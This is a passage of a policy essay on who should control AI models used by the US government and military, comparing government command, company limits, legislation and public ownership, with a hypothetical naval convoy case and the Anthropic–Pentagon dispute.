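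Public-utility rules suit cloud services better than AI models. Electricity is the same in a hospital as in a tank factory, and nobody expects the power company to judge how customers use it. A model does some of the customer's work, and its developer may know that it does certain tasks badly. A duty to serve everyone would also take away the developer's right to refuse, unless Congress made exceptions.

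In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes that Congress ban most AI by default in the functions most open to abuse, such as domestic intelligence and prosecutions, and then approve particular systems one at a time. Congress would not have to foresee every problem, which matters because the usual objection to legislation is that Congress is too slow and divided to regulate a technology that changes every few months. Agencies could test systems freely before asking for approval, and a new office would give Congress its own technical experts. O'Keefe accepts that gridlock could then block useful systems. The functions he suggests are also mostly domestic, so a model for planning operations abroad might not need approval.

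Congress has made some progress. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules for military AI in its draft of the annual defence bill, with the Republican majority accepting text that came largely from two Democrats. According to the Arms Control Association, the rules would require systems that operators can supervise and stop, records of how the systems select targets, and a database of failures and near misses. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated version of the whole bill on 8 December, but it wasn't yet law.

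### The state builds or owns enough

Some people think that no rule will be enough while the government has to rent the technology:

1. Relying on a few companies gives them power over national policy.
2. Contracts and laws can limit that power, but the skills and equipment stay with the companies.
3. The government already looks after dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons, and answers to Congress for them.
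4. A government with its own capability can turn down bad terms and judge what companies offer.
5. The state should therefore own enough of the AI stack to manage without any one supplier.

Sitaraman and Pascal call their version "public AI". The government would build data centres, train its own models on them, organise public data and hire engineers. It would also regulate private companies more like utilities. Dees prefers open models that the United States and its allies can examine and modify. Toh and Mullins emphasise the data systems that feed military models, and accept that their approach would be inefficient and expensive at first. None of them wants the government to stop buying from companies.

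Existing public projects still depend on private companies. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that a national programme providing computers for AI research relies on companies to contribute them, and that a Pentagon platform for building AI used a private cloud and a private contractor. The problem is worse further down the supply chain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) found that many steps in making AI have only one to three companies, whereas each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A government with its own data centres would still have to buy chips from NVIDIA or one of its few rivals.

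Moving the dependence to chips can still be worthwhile, because continuity mostly requires time to find another supplier. If the government owns the chips in its building and they last five years, it has much longer to find one than it would after losing a rented service.

The main drawback of a public model is that it could fall far behind private ones. Belfield estimated that the largest training run of 2030 could need five gigawatts of power and that the industry would have to invest hundreds of billions of dollars to reach that scale. The Energy Department's AI initiative, one of the projects Sitaraman and Pascal praise, had a budget request of $455 million. Supporters can answer that the government doesn't need the best model for every task. That is a good answer for routine planning and logistics, but a weak one for cyber defence, where attackers may have the better model.

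Public ownership also removes the private company that might refuse to help the government commit an abuse. O'Keefe points out that some soldiers and civil servants resist illegal orders because they have consciences and can go to prison for breaking the law. But the government could build AI systems that always obey. Sitaraman and Pascal note that the government has spied on civil rights leaders, and they call for strict privacy rules and independent oversight. Congress has to write those safeguards into law if they are to last, so public ownership needs legislation too.

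Buying shares in a company is a cheaper form of ownership, but it wouldn't give the Pentagon a copy of the company's model. It would give the Pentagon a financial interest in a supplier it is supposed to inspect. In June a Senate panel proposed limits on such investments and a board to oversee them (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*).

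### A flawed model in a crisis

Suppose a naval command has to send a supply convoy through a strait in 48 hours, during a standoff. It uses a commercial model to plan the route from hundreds of reports. The developer discovers that when two reports conflict, the model sometimes leaves out the older one without any warning to the user. In the developer's tests, 3 percent of plans missed a known threat for this reason. A fix will take ten days. The developer wants to withdraw the model immediately, but the commanders want to keep using it.

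| Arrangement | Who decides | Who bears the cost of error | Who would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government commands | The commander or the defence secretary | The crews, and officials if the error becomes public | The command, if the developer warns it |
| Companies set limits | The developer | The crews, and the developer if it loses the contract | The developer knows the flaw but not the plan |
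| Legislation sets duties | An official named in the law | The crews, and whoever the law says must pay | The command, independent testers and Congress |
| The state owns the model | The defence secretary or the president | The crews, and taxpayers | Possibly only a few officials |

If the government has final authority, the developer can warn the navy about the flaw and decline to supply the next version, but NSPM-11's assurance clause is meant to stop the developer from switching the model off. The commander knows how urgent the convoy is and can weigh that against the flaw. But a commander with 48 hours left may dismiss the warning too readily, and secrecy could hide the consequences for decades.

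If the developer decided, it could immediately stop a model running on its own servers. If the navy had its own copy, the developer would have to enforce its contract in court, and a ruling would be unlikely before the convoy left. The developer would also not know about the convoy, so stopping the model might leave the planners with a worse method.

No law currently covers this case. A sensible one might require the developer to warn the command within an hour. A named official could then keep the model in use for up to 72 hours, but would have to send written reasons to independent testers and Congress. The law could also make the developer pay for harm from a flaw it had hidden, and the government pay for harm from one it had accepted. But Congress would have written these limits years earlier, perhaps with a different kind of emergency in mind.

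If the state owns the model, any dispute over whether to keep using it despite a flaw is within the government, and the defence secretary or the president can settle it quickly. But a model with only government users gets less everyday testing, so flaws might take longer to find. Officials who want to keep the model could also order the engineer who found a flaw to say nothing. It would help if the engineer could report the flaw directly to an inspector general.

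The crews face the same physical danger under all four arrangements, and none of the arrangements gives them the decision.

### Facts and authority

The disagreement over the convoy is partly about facts. The model's 3 percent error rate means little without the error rate of planners working by hand. If the planners would miss a threat in 8 percent of plans, withdrawing the model makes the convoy less safe. If they would miss a threat in only 1 percent, the developer is right. The developer knows the model's error rate, but only the command can estimate its planners' rate.

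A third option may be better than either side's choice. The command could keep the model and have two officers check the older reports by hand. It can do this only if the developer explains the flaw, so it is worth requiring developers to warn promptly and share test results under any of the four arrangements. People who disagree about who should decide can still support this requirement.

Suppose both sides accept the figures and still disagree. The safest route for the crews passes close to a fishing fleet. The developer objects to the danger to the fishermen, and the commander thinks the cargo is worth the risk. No test can settle this, because they disagree about who may weigh those lives against the mission. The developer's knowledge of its model doesn't help here, and the commander at least answers to elected officials and military law. This is a reason to leave the decision about a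 model already in use to a named official, under a law that requires a warning and a written record. The developer should remain free to withhold the next version.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon also mixed the two kinds of question. Whether Anthropic could switch off Claude Gov was a question of fact, which the evidence settled. Another is how often Claude would misidentify a target, which tests could measure. But tests can't determine how rare those mistakes must be before a weapon may fire without a person's approval, or whether the government should be able to track millions of its citizens. The D.C. Circuit deferred to the Pentagon's view of the risk and didn't resolve those questions either.

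Secrecy makes the two kinds of question harder to separate. When people can't see the test results, a disagreement about a model's error rate becomes one about whether to trust the Pentagon or the company. An independent body that could examine the results would help resolve more of these disagreements.

To help readers check whether their views about authority are consistent, Rozenshtein asks them to imagine a new president in 2029 who wants to stop using xAI's technology because the company won't support civil rights enforcement. Many people who now want companies to be able to set limits would probably side with that president. Rozenshtein would let the company keep its limits and let the government find another supplier, whichever party was in power.
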